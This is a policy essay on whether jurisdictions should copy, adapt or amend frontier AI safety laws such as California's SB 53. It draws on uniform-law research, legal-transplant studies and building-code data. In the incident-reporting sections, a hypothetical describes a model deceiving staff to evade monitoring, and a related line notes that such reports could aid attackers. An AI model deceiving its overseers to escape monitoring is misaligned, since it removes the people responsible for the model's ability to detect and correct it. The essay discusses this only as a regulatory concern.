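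Suppose, using invented figures, that a state wants to add a testing requirement that would cost five firms $2 million a year each, or $10 million in total. If the tests would lower the yearly chance of an incident that does $1 billion in damage from 3% to 2%, the expected saving is 1% of $1 billion, which is also $10 million. The requirement then breaks even, leaving aside learning and comparability. If the incident would cost $10 billion, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. If the firms already run the same tests for another regulator, the added cost and the gain are both close to zero, and the loss of comparability may decide whether the requirement is worth adding.

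The inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses, and a legislature could never confirm from the record that its rule had cut the yearly chance of an incident from 3% to 2%, because that would mean one incident every 50 years on average instead of one every 33. It is probably more useful for legislators to work backwards, calculating how large the reduction in risk would have to be to justify the cost and then asking the bill's sponsor how the provision could plausibly achieve it. A test that has previously caught dangerous behaviour before release might reduce the risk by one percentage point, but an extra heading in a published report is unlikely to.

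The rule above gives a sensible answer only if legislators also count gains and costs to people outside the state. Suppose the state has 4% of the country's people and the incident is equally likely to harm anyone in the country. Its residents then receive only $400,000 of the $10 million benefit, and they bear very little of the cost if none of the five firms is located there. A legislature that counts only its own residents will therefore tend to regard compliance as free if the state has no developers and expensive if it has several, largely regardless of whether the requirement is a good one.

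State legislators have little electoral reason to avoid imposing costs on other states, and uniform acts may not solve this problem. Kobayashi and Ribstein point out that legislators who gain from imposing such costs have the same incentive to reject a uniform law that would stop them.

### When everyone copies the same mistake

The rule so far treats one state's decision in isolation. When many jurisdictions use the same text, they also share its errors.

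Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten jurisdictions need a clause for the same purpose. They could all adopt a well-drafted common clause, which has a 20% chance of failing and would fail in all ten at once. Or each could write its own. Local drafters are less expert, so each local clause has a 30% chance of failing, but the failures are independent. Most jurisdictions could also copy the common clause while one or two write their own.

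| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance that all ten fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Nine copies, one independent draft | 2.1 | 6% | 44% |
| Eight copies, two independent drafts | 2.2 | 1.8% | 61% |
| Ten independent drafts | 3 | 0.0006% | 97% |

If each clause protects only the people who live under it, the average number of failures matters most, and copying is better because it averages two failures while independent drafting averages three. Independent drafting still has an advantage if a failure everywhere would be much more than ten times as bad as a failure in one place.

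The calculation changes when a few firms sell the same models everywhere, because one jurisdiction's rule can then affect all ten. If a clause fails by being too weak, a single sound clause elsewhere may be enough to make the firms take precautions that protect everyone. The relevant column is therefore the chance that all ten fail. That chance is 20% if all ten jurisdictions copy the same clause and 6% if one drafts its own, so a single independent draft provides most of the available protection.

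But a needlessly burdensome clause can burden users everywhere even if only one draft contains it, so for this kind of failure the last column is the relevant one. With ten independent drafts, at least one such clause is almost certain. Independent drafting therefore protects well against rules that are too weak, but is very likely to produce one that is too strict. A legislator who wants to depart from the common text on a provision should be able to say whether weakness or strictness is the greater worry there.

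Real drafts are also less independent than the invented ones, because drafters read the same statutes and hear from the same lobbyists. If there is a 10% chance that all ten drafters make the same mistake, the chance that all ten clauses fail rises from 0.0006% to about 10%, half the risk from copying. To be much use as insurance, a local clause has to differ in how it works, not just in its wording.

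### How far one jurisdiction's rules travel

Large markets often set the terms for products sold elsewhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the EU is the source. For frontier AI, the best evidence so far is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document that explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, the company named two sets of rules, California's act and the EU's Code of Practice. The document serves as the company's frontier AI framework under the act and as the public summary of its safety and security framework under the Code.

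Mondaq's alert says the document was expressly designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. That goes beyond the text, which mentions neither New York nor Illinois and otherwise refers only to "various frontier AI laws". The alert may still be right in substance, since a document that satisfies California's law will probably meet most requirements of the other two, which are similar. But the document is better evidence of convergence between California and the EU than among the three states.

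OpenAI combines the California and EU rules quite thoroughly. It uses one term, "systemic risk", for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The $1 billion damage figure comes from California's definition, and the section on harmful manipulation covers a European category. The company promises to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, as California requires. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it first reduces them sufficiently.

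That last promise corresponds to the EU rule that California's statute lacks. But OpenAI has put it in the document it designates as its California framework, and California law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state's Attorney General could therefore arguably enforce the promise.

However, OpenAI kept some duties regional. It promises to update a model's risk report when the reasons for considering it safe no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its promise to draft a remediation plan after a breach refers only to the EU Code. An American company is responsible for compliance in California and an Irish one in the EU. So rules spread most easily when they concern the model itself or the company's general procedures, because a firm can limit a reporting duty to one regulator much more cheaply than it can train a separate model.

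A firm can also delay a release in a strict jurisdiction or leave the market. Few developers would give up California, New York and Illinois, but a small country has less leverage. If it adopts an unusually strict rule, its residents may get the model late or not at all. Small jurisdictions therefore have a reason to stay close to a common text, or at least to deviate in ways that are cheap to comply with.

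It is harder to say how much the laws changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company already had its own Preparedness Framework, which it still uses to manage the most serious risks. The new document shows that a developer will write one set of policies for several regimes, but not that it would have taken fewer precautions without those regimes.

It also does not show that the developer will keep its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report by Capital, says the group could not find the framework's risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking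 the law and says it evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control.

The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework is open to dispute. In it, OpenAI says that it documents the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports required by California, but it does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. It has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation. Still, the dispute shows a weakness of relying on one jurisdiction to protect the rest. OpenAI's policies apply in many places, but for now the only state official who can enforce them is California's Attorney General. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A state that copies California's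 text verbatim will share its drafting errors, but it gets its own enforcer, who may act when California's does not.

### Which uniform laws states adopt

American states have been deciding whether to accept common texts for more than a century, so there is some evidence on how well they do it. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) examined the proposals of the Uniform Law Commission, which by then covered virtually every area of state law. They used cost-benefit analysis to judge whether uniformity would be efficient for each proposal, and compared the results with what state legislatures had adopted.

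*The non-uniformity of uniform laws*, a later article by Kobayashi, summarises the test they applied. Under this test, uniformity is efficient when several states' laws might apply to the same conduct and people cannot easily tell which one will or settle the question by contract. Accidents and quick commercial sales are examples. Uniformity is inefficient for large or long-term contracts, because the parties can agree to use a particular state's law.

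States tended to adopt the commission's proposals widely in the first group of subjects and to reject them in the second. States with fewer legislative resources adopted more proposals, perhaps because they relied on the commission for drafting help. Fewer states adopted the commission's "model" acts than the acts it urged them to enact uniformly. But the commission also proposed many laws for which uniformity was inefficient, and some passed because of its influence. Ribstein and Kobayashi therefore concluded that relying on central drafters may in many cases be unnecessary and perverse.

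By their test, frontier AI safety is mostly suited to uniform law. Several states' laws apply to the same model, and the victims of a catastrophe will not have signed a contract with the developer. The only condition missing is uncertainty about which law applies.

The study has important limits, though. Ribstein and Kobayashi themselves decided where uniformity was efficient, and others might have classified the subjects differently. States can also change individual provisions when they adopt an act, so adoption does not guarantee identical wording. Kobayashi acknowledges that the data do not show whether the commission creates more uniformity than the states would have reached without it. The study measured what legislatures enacted, so it does not show whether the laws worked.

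Some evidence suggests that states can converge without help. In *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995) studied state laws on limited liability companies, a form of business that spread state by state. They found significant uniformity where its benefits exceeded its costs, and they rejected the explanation that legislatures were merely imitating one another. In their 1999 article, they report that a model text from the American Bar Association produced more uniformity in these laws than the commission's official act did.

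Frontier AI law has developed in a similar way. No commission drafted a text, yet CSIS found the states converging even while the federal government opposed their attempts to regulate. The convergence has also been quick, whereas the commission's Uniform Sales Act took from 1906 to 1947 to reach 34 states, according to Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*. But Kobayashi and Ribstein trust spontaneous uniformity because a text has to survive competition with others, and SB 53 has not yet faced much competition. The same companies and advocates worked on several of the bills, so herd behaviour is a more plausible explanation here than it was for company law.

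Some scholars think critics of uniform laws are too hard on the people who draft them. Linarelli (2002), in *The Economics of Uniform Laws and Uniform Lawmaking*, notes that interest groups influence ordinary legislatures as well as uniform drafters. The fair comparison is between a uniform text and the laws that real legislatures would otherwise pass. Sometimes local laws stay different because a powerful domestic group profits from the difference. Linarelli argues that the research gives governments no general reason to avoid uniformity, but does not claim that uniformity is always better. A legislator who distrusts SB 53 because of the lobbying behind it should therefore ask whether a local bill would attract any less lobbying.

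### The patchwork dispute

Opponents of differing state laws usually call them a "patchwork". In July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argued against them in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He would prefer a federal law but says that, without one, states should pass laws that "mirror one another". He thinks additional provisions make the laws harder for regulators to enforce and take developers' resources away from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. He also argues that states lack the expertise and access to classified information needed for highly technical reviews. He is happy for states to experiment in other areas, such as youth protection and electricity policy.

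The Trump administration has made a similar complaint. KPMG reports that an executive order is meant to limit "regulatory fragmentation" and state AI laws that are "onerous and excessive", though it was not yet clear whether the administration would use it to challenge the three frontier laws.

The point about expertise is strong. Fifty state laboratories for testing dangerous capabilities would waste scarce specialists, and most would probably do the testing badly. The point about small companies is weaker, because the most expensive duties in these laws apply only to large frontier developers. Lehane does not estimate what the differences between state laws cost, and with only California's law in force, there has been little to measure.

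People made the same complaint about state variation in the early days of online shopping, when many thought regulation by individual states was unworkable because internet firms would either escape it or have to obey every state at once. Ribstein and Kobayashi (2001) disputed this in *State Regulation of Electronic Commerce* and argued that state regulation had several advantages. But much of their earlier case for competition between states relied on businesses and customers being able to choose the applicable law by contract. Such a choice does not help people who are injured by a developer's model but never dealt with the developer.

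Kobayashi and Ribstein's argument about speed applies better, because AI is changing much faster than the software licences they used as an example. They wrote in 1999 that uniform laws change in occasional jumps, with long delays while the drafters revise the text and the states deliberate again. They thought this a poor way to regulate fast-moving technology. Drafters worked for about four years on the proposed law for software licences. The American Law Institute withdrew from the project, the Uniform Law Commission went ahead alone, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted the result.

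Using an economic model of international regulatory agreements, Maggi and Mrázová's *Harmonization...What Else?* (2024) found only limited support for a version of the widespread suspicion that companies favour common rules because they expect weak ones. So OpenAI's enthusiasm for mirrored laws is not in itself a reason to reject them. But legislators should know that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan is for Congress to codify the state laws and then preempt the states, replacing their laws with federal law. Whatever the states have agreed on by then could become hard to change.

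Lehane's own list of essential provisions includes independent audits, which Illinois legislators had added less than two months earlier by departing from the text they were copying. States would lose additions like this if they all mirrored one another.

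## Adopting a standard in full

A state that took Lehane's advice literally would enact its neighbours' text unchanged. The usual American example of how this can work is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, bank deposits, secured loans and most other everyday business dealings. Every state has enacted it except Louisiana, which adopted only parts and still applies its own civil code to sales and leases, as Aguilar explains in *UCC Article 2A Not Enacted; the Louisiana Lease of Movables Act Applicable*.

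### Why the states enacted the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Law Commission first tried to cover commercial law one act at a time. Minahan (1977), in *The Eroding Uniformity of the Uniform Commercial Code*, counts 48 enactments of the Commission's 1896 act on cheques and promissory notes, but only 10 of its act on conditional sales. Courts made little effort to interpret the acts uniformly. By 1914 they had decided 86 cases on whether an old debt counts as value given for a note, and in 35 the judges did not cite the relevant section.

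The commission and the American Law Institute then combined the separate acts into one code, which they offered to the states in 1951. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code*, a short official history, explains that a business that trades across state lines wants to know that courts everywhere will enforce its contracts in the same way. That fits Ribstein and Kobayashi's finding that states tend to accept uniform laws on quick commercial sales. Banks, law firms and other businesses wanted the code enough to help pay for the drafting.

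Even so, only six states had enacted it by 1960. New York's Law Revision Commission had criticised the first official text, and many lawyers elsewhere wanted to wait for New York. The sponsors responded with a 1956 version that changed 69% of the sections. Of the 228 changes for which they named a source of criticism, 134 referred to the New York commission. So most states enacted a text whose sponsors had already dealt with many of the objections from New York, the most important holdout. Nobody has yet reviewed SB 53 in this way for the states that might copy it.

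The Uniform Commercial Code also costs a state little to run. Apart from an office that files notices of secured loans, it relies mainly on existing courts and on buyers, sellers and lenders who sue each other. The frontier-AI laws give private parties no right to sue, so only officials can enforce them. The code's success is therefore weaker evidence for copying SB 53 than it first appears.

### The variation that survives

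By the time 49 states had enacted the Uniform Commercial Code, their legislatures had made about 775 amendments of their own, or roughly 16 per state. Article 9, on secured loans, accounted for 337 of them by November 1966. The code's sponsors set up a Permanent Editorial Board in 1961 to discourage such changes, but it has no authority over legislatures.

These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it was. Ohio reputedly changed more of the text than any state except New York, but *Variations in the Ohio Enactment of the Uniform Commercial Code* (Auerbach and Goldston, 1962) found few changes of substance there. Auerbach and Goldston had both helped to adapt the code for Ohio and get it passed. The drafters renumbered the sections to match Ohio's statute book, merged some because a chapter could hold only 98 sections, and replaced general references to other laws with specific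 ones. They also kept an old Ohio time limit on certain suits against banks. Some differences were mistakes, such as an extra "not" in a rule on the sale of goods.

A legislature that copies SB 53 will have to make similar edits to replace its references to California's Attorney General, Labor Code and public records act. Each edit is another opportunity to reverse a provision's meaning by inserting a "not".

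Courts can also disagree about identical words. Judges in Illinois and Ohio held that farmers could be "merchants" under the code, while an Alabama court held that they could not. States also differ on whether judges may rely on the drafters' official comments. A Georgia appeals court suggested that the comments were binding, while a Colorado statute bars judges from using them to infer what the legislature intended. Minahan did not object when a state weighed uniformity against a clear local policy and chose the policy, but he thought many of the disputes were too minor to involve any policy.

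He was writing in 1977, and courts or legislatures may have settled some of these conflicts since, but some variation remains. New York adopted the 2001 revision of the code's general provisions only in December 2014, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) noted that the state had again added provisions of its own.

### The transplant effect

Most American states share a common-law tradition, and their lawyers already understood the ideas in the code. A country that borrows a foreign law may have neither advantage. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries to test how much this matters.

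Berkowitz and colleagues first looked at where each country had got its formal legal system, in most cases in the nineteenth century. Ten countries, including England, France, Germany and the United States, had largely developed their own. The other 39 had imported theirs. They called an importer receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the basic principles of that law. Eleven countries qualified, including Australia, because British settlers brought English law with them, and Japan, because its drafters studied French and German models and left room for local custom. The remaining 28 were unreceptive. Colombia, for example, copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly, and its legislators made their few changes without understanding how these might affect business.

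An informed choice between alternatives is enough to count as adaptation in this sense, so a country can adopt a law word for word and still be receptive.

The researchers measured "legality", meaning how well legal institutions work, with an index of five ratings for the period 1980–95. These covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that the government would seize property and the risk that it would repudiate contracts. The main regression gave this result:

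legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if unreceptive) − 2.1 (if the law is of French origin) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

The penalty for unreceptive borrowing is 3.0 points, about 70% of a standard deviation, which is larger than the penalty for French law. The data showed no significant difference between receptive importers and countries that had developed their own law.

In a second regression, unreceptive borrowing had no direct effect on national income per head, but each additional point of legality was associated with an increase of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of that income. Losing 3.0 points therefore corresponds to a fall of about 0.99 in the logarithm, which divides income by about 2.7. By this arithmetic, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been roughly $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had borrowed its law receptively.

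The Colombian figure should not be taken literally, because countries did not become receptive at random. Settlers who took English law to Australia also took money, skills and political connections, and the regression cannot separate the effect of knowing the law from the effect of everything else they brought. OECD membership is a poor control for this because it overlaps heavily with receptivity. Of the 28 unreceptive countries, 24 were outside the OECD, while 18 of the other 21 were members. Membership may also be partly a result of good legal institutions, as the researchers themselves acknowledge.

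Reclassifying doubtful cases such as Mexico, Spain and the United States made little difference to the result, and a different set of ratings for 1997–98 gave a larger penalty, 87% of a standard deviation. These checks address errors in classification and measurement, but not causes the analysis left out.

The regression also offers very little evidence to a legislature deciding whether to adapt a text, because it does not separate adaptation from familiarity with the imported law. Only Japan, Israel, Argentina and Chile counted as receptive through adaptation alone, while the other seven were already familiar with the law. The regression concerns whole legal systems, so it cannot predict what will happen to a single safety statute. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously advise governments to borrow from countries with a similar legal heritage, or else to spend heavily on information and training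 before they adopt the law. This advice is sensible, but their examples support it more than their estimates do.

### Does the law travel, or only the words?

Comparative lawyers have debated the same question more abstractly. Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants* that lawmakers borrow constantly and that rules move easily between places with little else in common. He denied that a society's laws are usually a product of that society.

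Pierre Legrand answered that legal transplants are impossible. He argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning people give them, which comes from their culture. When a legislature copies the words, local lawyers and officials interpret them according to their own assumptions, so it ends up with a different rule.

Watson replied that he and Legrand were largely talking about different things, because Legrand would not call something a transplant unless the culture came with it. Watson thought that a society that copies another's rules and institutions has been profoundly influenced by that society's law, whatever it then does with them. If he is right, much of the dispute is about what counts as success. A historian may be satisfied that the text was adopted, but a legislator who wants fewer accidents needs it to have an effect. Legrand's warning is more useful to the legislator, even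 if "impossible" is too strong.

Berkowitz and colleagues give examples that support the warning. A simple ban on stealing raises new questions where people own property in common. In early twentieth-century China, many businesses called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family firms.

Legrand's point applies more to some provisions than others. SB 53's 15-day deadline means the same thing everywhere, but the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk" will depend on how the developer and the local agency interpret it. If the agency has no view, the developer will decide what it means.

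### Adopting a label

Economists can study nominal adoption more closely in accounting, where they can observe individual firms before and after they switch to the same standards. Many companies have moved from national rules to the International Financial Reporting Standards or their predecessors, some by choice and others because the law required it. The standards leave companies considerable discretion, so a firm can adopt them and change very little.

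Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, tried to tell such firms from the rest. They classified each firm as a "serious" or a "label" adopter based on changes around the time of the switch in its incentives to report openly, its actual reporting, and the reporting environment outside the firm. They then measured liquidity (how easily investors can trade a company's shares) and the cost of capital (the return investors demand for providing money).

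Among firms that switched voluntarily, the average effect was often zero. That average combined serious adopters, which gained liquidity and had a lower cost of capital, with label adopters, which saw neither benefit. The results were similar when the law made firms switch.

This does not prove that the standards work when firms take them seriously, because serious adopters were often changing their whole approach to investors at the same time. The market might have rewarded that change under the old rules too. Daske and colleagues urge caution about crediting the standards with the gains for this reason. The finding about label adopters is more useful to legislators, because it suggests that formal adoption achieves little if nothing else changes.

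Governments can also adopt a standard in name only. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, allows for this by scoring the parts of an incident-reporting system separately. The first criterion is whether the law requires reports, which a country can satisfy by copying a page of SB 53. The second is whether an official channel exists to receive reports, and the third is whether the government has published records since 2024 of receiving or handling specific incidents.

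### What the agency needs

California already had an institution suited to receiving SB 53 reports. Its Office of Emergency Services ran the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose main mission, according to the statute published by FindLaw, is to make cyber incidents less likely and less severe. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* now links to a secure portal for the reports. Still, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, in the trade publication Maginative, questioned whether the office would know what to do with a report about a deceptive model.

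An adopter elsewhere should check that its agency has the following before it copies a duty to report:

- Staff who can read a risk assessment. They need to notice which tests the developer left out and to judge whether the results support its conclusion. This takes experience of testing models, which lawyers and general cybersecurity staff often lack.
- Secure handling of confidential reports. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal use to people with a specific need to know. A description of how a model got round its monitoring could help an attacker, and a shared mailbox is a bad place for it.
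- Power to enforce the duty and to ask questions. SB 53's reporting section, as CounselStack reproduces it, lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but does not oblige it to answer follow-up questions. A country that copies only this section will also leave behind the penalties, which are elsewhere in the act.
- Some leverage over foreign developers. California has several of the largest ones within its borders. A country with no developers needs another hold on them, such as local assets, government contracts or a market that they would be sorry to lose. Otherwise a fine is just a letter.

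These requirements matter most for confidential reports, because nobody outside government can make up for an agency that ignores them.

### A small country copies the reporting duty

Many governments could face this problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that impose or recommend a reporting duty, and the other 78 were confirmed absences of any such provision. A government without one could easily copy California's section, which is short and recent.

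Suppose a country of three million people copies the standard in full and names its telecoms regulator as the recipient of incident reports. The regulator employs lawyers and radio engineers, but nobody there has ever tested an AI model. Months later, a developer in San Francisco discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to evade their monitoring, in a way dangerous enough to count as a critical safety incident. Fifteen days after the discovery, the developer sends the same report to California and to the regulator.

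The report only has to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. In California the Office of Emergency Services must review it. The regulator's duty officer cannot tell from the report whether the danger is over, whether the country's hospitals and ministries use the affected model, or what those that use it should do. The officer could ask the developer but would not know whether to believe the answer, and so files the report.

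The country has gained little, and it now stores a sensitive document that it may not be able to protect. Parliament also wrongly believes that someone is watching for dangerous incidents, so it is less likely to pay for that work.

This was one of the easier cases, because SB 53 makes such deception reportable before anyone is hurt. With other dangers, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out, the developer may see the trigger but not the harm. For example, it may see a model help someone build a weapon but never learn what the user did next. The evidence of harm may turn up in a hospital or police laboratory in the small country. Somebody there would have to connect it with an AI model, and the copied section does not give anyone that job.

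### When the duty is still worth copying

The best reply is that the reporting duty adds almost no work for developers and gives the country information it could not get otherwise. SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens. A developer that has already written its report for California can send a second copy in minutes.

The country also cannot count on getting the report from California, where it is exempt from public records requests. The reporting section allows officials to pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Companies may redact what they call trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious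 harm within their borders (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie), and a reporting duty in their own law is the most direct way to get them.

This reply is right if the developer will actually file and the recipient can act on the report in time. Acting in time need not require a large agency. SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that there will probably be few reports, although California's first annual summary, due in 2027, will give a better idea. One trained official, a deputy and an up-to-date list of which public bodies use which models might be enough to decide whom to warn. To ration their time, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests only monitoring types of incident that are rare or have never happened, and investigating those that are spreading quickly or have become common without any remedy. For frontier models, the monitoring should not be too passive, because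 the worst types of incident will be in the first group until one happens. The same paper proposes regional hubs to train local investigators, and several small countries could share the cost of a hub. A government may also be able to rely on a foreign regulator's findings, if it has arranged to receive them.

Even if no one reads the reports required by the duty when they arrive, they can still form an archive. That has some value, because a later parliament or a newly hired specialist could learn from old reports what to regulate. But an archive doesn't help with urgent information, such as a 24-hour warning that people are in imminent danger, which is useless a year later.

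If a legislature wants the information but has not yet hired anyone to read the reports, it can enact the section now and delay its start until the agency has named an official to read them and a deputy to cover holidays.

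## Adopting part of a standard or amending it

A legislature that cannot administer a whole standard may adopt only the parts it can, or amend the parts that don't suit it. American states and cities have done this with building codes for decades. Researchers have studied the results, but they have measured the benefits of the codes much better than the cost of amending them.

### Omitting, weakening and adding

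A legislature can leave out a chapter of a model standard, weaken a clause or add a duty. People easily confuse these changes because each produces a statute that closely resembles the standard.

Omissions are the easiest changes to notice. Anyone comparing Connecticut's frontier-AI law with California's will see that Connecticut does not require a safety framework. Weakening is harder to spot because the section heading remains. For example, many flood rules require freeboard, which is extra height above the expected flood level. If a city deletes that requirement, its code still has a section on raising houses, and the city can truthfully tell a buyer that it regulates flood risk.

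An added duty, such as the audits in Illinois, normally leaves the original duties unchanged, so a company that complies with the longer text also complies with the original. But an amendment can also make a text longer and weaker, as California's legislators did with SB 53 when they specified that some incidents count only if they cause injury. To classify an amendment, legislators should compare what a company could lawfully do before and after it.

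### Provisions that depend on each other

Two provisions are complements if they achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone. The clearest case in frontier-AI law is a developer's duty to follow its own published framework, combined with audits and whistleblower protection. The duty does little unless someone can find out whether the developer is complying, and these are the main ways to do so.

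As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a test that costs $300,000, and the penalty for skipping it is $1 million. An audit would reveal the breach half the time, and a protected employee would report it 40% of the time, independently of the audit. Nobody else would notice it.

| Checks in the law | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Cheaper course for the developer |
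|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and whistleblower protection | 70% | $700,000 | Run the test |
| Audits only | 50% | $500,000 | Run the test |
| Whistleblower protection only | 40% | $400,000 | Run the test |
| Neither | 0% | $0 | Skip the test |

Removing one check does not change what the developer does, so each check looks dispensable when legislators bargain over it separately. Removing both makes the duty ineffective, even though its wording is unchanged. The size of the penalty also matters. If the test cost $2 million, running it would not be cheaper than skipping it, even if the developer were certain to be caught. Real developers also care about their reputations and won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but if legislators could rely on reputation, they would have little need for the statute.

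Legislators have been removing checks on developers from frontier-AI bills. CSIS's comparison found that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. The act also has no whistleblower protection, so New York's officials will have to find breaches some other way. California's legislators also dropped audits but kept the whistleblower section. The Massachusetts bill also leaves outside evaluation optional. Michigan's bill would require it but is not close to passing.

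The dependence is mutual, because an auditor needs a framework to audit against, and an employee can report a broken promise only if the company has made one.

### How American jurisdictions use the International Codes

The International Code Council, a private standards body, publishes 15 model codes, known as the I-Codes, and revises them every three years. Anyone can propose a change, and officials from government departments vote on it. The International Residential Code covers houses, and the International Building Code covers most other buildings.

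*Building Codes Save* (2020), a study by the federal disaster agency FEMA, reports that the federal government neither writes nor enforces building codes, so each state decides how they become law. Many states adopt a code for the whole state and require local officials to enforce it, while others leave the decision to cities and counties or tell them which codes they may choose from. Adopters typically amend the text, raising some standards and lowering others. Some states forbid local governments to weaken the code, for instance by removing freeboard (extra height above the expected flood level) or reducing the wind speed that a building must withstand.

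Amendments can also be copied from a model. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), whose members pay for compliance before they can pass the cost on, is preparing a toolkit of cost analyses and recommended amendments. Members will use it when states and cities adopt the 2027 codes, according to NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026). A local official may therefore receive the same amendment that colleagues in other states are considering, and should find out who drafted it. The same page reports that a Californian proposal for the areas with the highest wildfire risk passed in committee but failed at a later hearing. California can still adopt that rule as a local addition to its own code.

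Few jurisdictions have a current code that they have not weakened. *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025), from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM), cites FEMA's finding that 21% of jurisdictions, with 38% of the population, had adopted current, hazard-resistant codes. Five years earlier, FEMA had reported that 65% of counties, cities and towns had not adopted modern codes, which implies that 35% had.

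This was not necessarily a decline, because the test had changed. In 2020 a modern code meant the 2015 or 2018 edition. FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) requires the 2021 or 2024 edition, so a city that passed in 2020 and kept the same code would now fail. A jurisdiction also fails if it weakens a provision on a hazard for which it is at high risk. The 79% that fail include places with no code, an old edition, or a weakened current edition, so the total does not show how common weakening is.

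### What modern codes save

FEMA's 2020 study modeled disaster damage to 18.1 million buildings constructed since 2000. For each building, it compared the expected losses under the code in force at the time of construction with the losses under older rules. It estimated that the I-Codes and similar codes save $1.6 billion a year in damage to buildings and their contents: about $1.06 billion from hurricane winds, $484 million from floods and $60 million from earthquakes. About half of the buildings showed a saving. Florida, Texas, California and South Carolina accounted for 80% of the savings.

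The researchers modelled only physical damage, leaving out deaths, lost income and the cost of building to the code. FEMA says that hurricane protection adds $4,500 to the cost of a $300,000 home and avoids $1,600 in losses a year, or $48,000 over 30 years. That home cannot be typical of the whole country, because dividing the study's wind savings by the 9.2 million buildings in its wind model gives only about $115 a year each, or roughly $3,500 over 30 years. Most of the benefit therefore goes to exposed places. The average building does not necessarily lose money, because the average includes buildings in places that never adopted a modern code, and protection costs less where winds are lighter.

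The National Association of Home Builders' *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) accepts that the I-Codes greatly reduce damage, but argues that many of the biggest improvements in houses came with the 2003 to 2012 editions and that later editions mostly added other costs. It also argues that hazard provisions are not worth their cost where disasters are rare. Builders have an interest in cheaper construction, but FEMA's study can't refute these arguments because it did not model costs.

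The National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS) report *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) estimates that designing buildings to the 2018 codes instead of 1990-era rules saves $11 for every $1 spent. Earthquake provisions return the most, at $12 per dollar, followed by hurricane provisions at $10 and flood provisions at $6, according to the International Code Council's *NIBS releases study on value of mitigation*. These ratios include avoided deaths and injuries, so they are higher than ratios based only on damage to buildings. They are national averages, and the institute warns that they vary by location. The International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped fund this part of the work, according to NIBS's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves 2019 Report* (2019).

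The most convincing evidence comes from insurance claims in Florida. Hurricane Andrew exposed poor construction there in 1992, and the state adopted a strict statewide code in response about a decade later. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) uses ten years of insured losses to compare homes built before and after the change. An earlier version of the study covered 593,663 claims, more than $8 billion in losses and about an eighth of Florida's homes, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. The researchers used data on wind strength and duration in 18 storms to isolate the code's effect.

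*Building for Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) reports that homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones. The reduction rises to 72% after counting the claims that owners of newer homes never had to make. Some of the difference could be due to age, since roofs wear out under any code, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of age from that of the code.

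The estimates of value for money vary more. The earlier version put the added cost at $3,254 for an average new home and the reduction in damage at $10,093 over ten years, or about $3.10 saved per dollar spent. Seven hurricanes hit Florida in that decade, so the figure may be too high for a decade with fewer. A 50-year projection gave $2.37. The published paper reports $6 per dollar and a payback period of about eight years, while *Building for Disaster* gives ratios from 2.67 to 7.93, depending on the sample. All of these ratios are above one, so the code was probably worth having, but no single ratio is settled.

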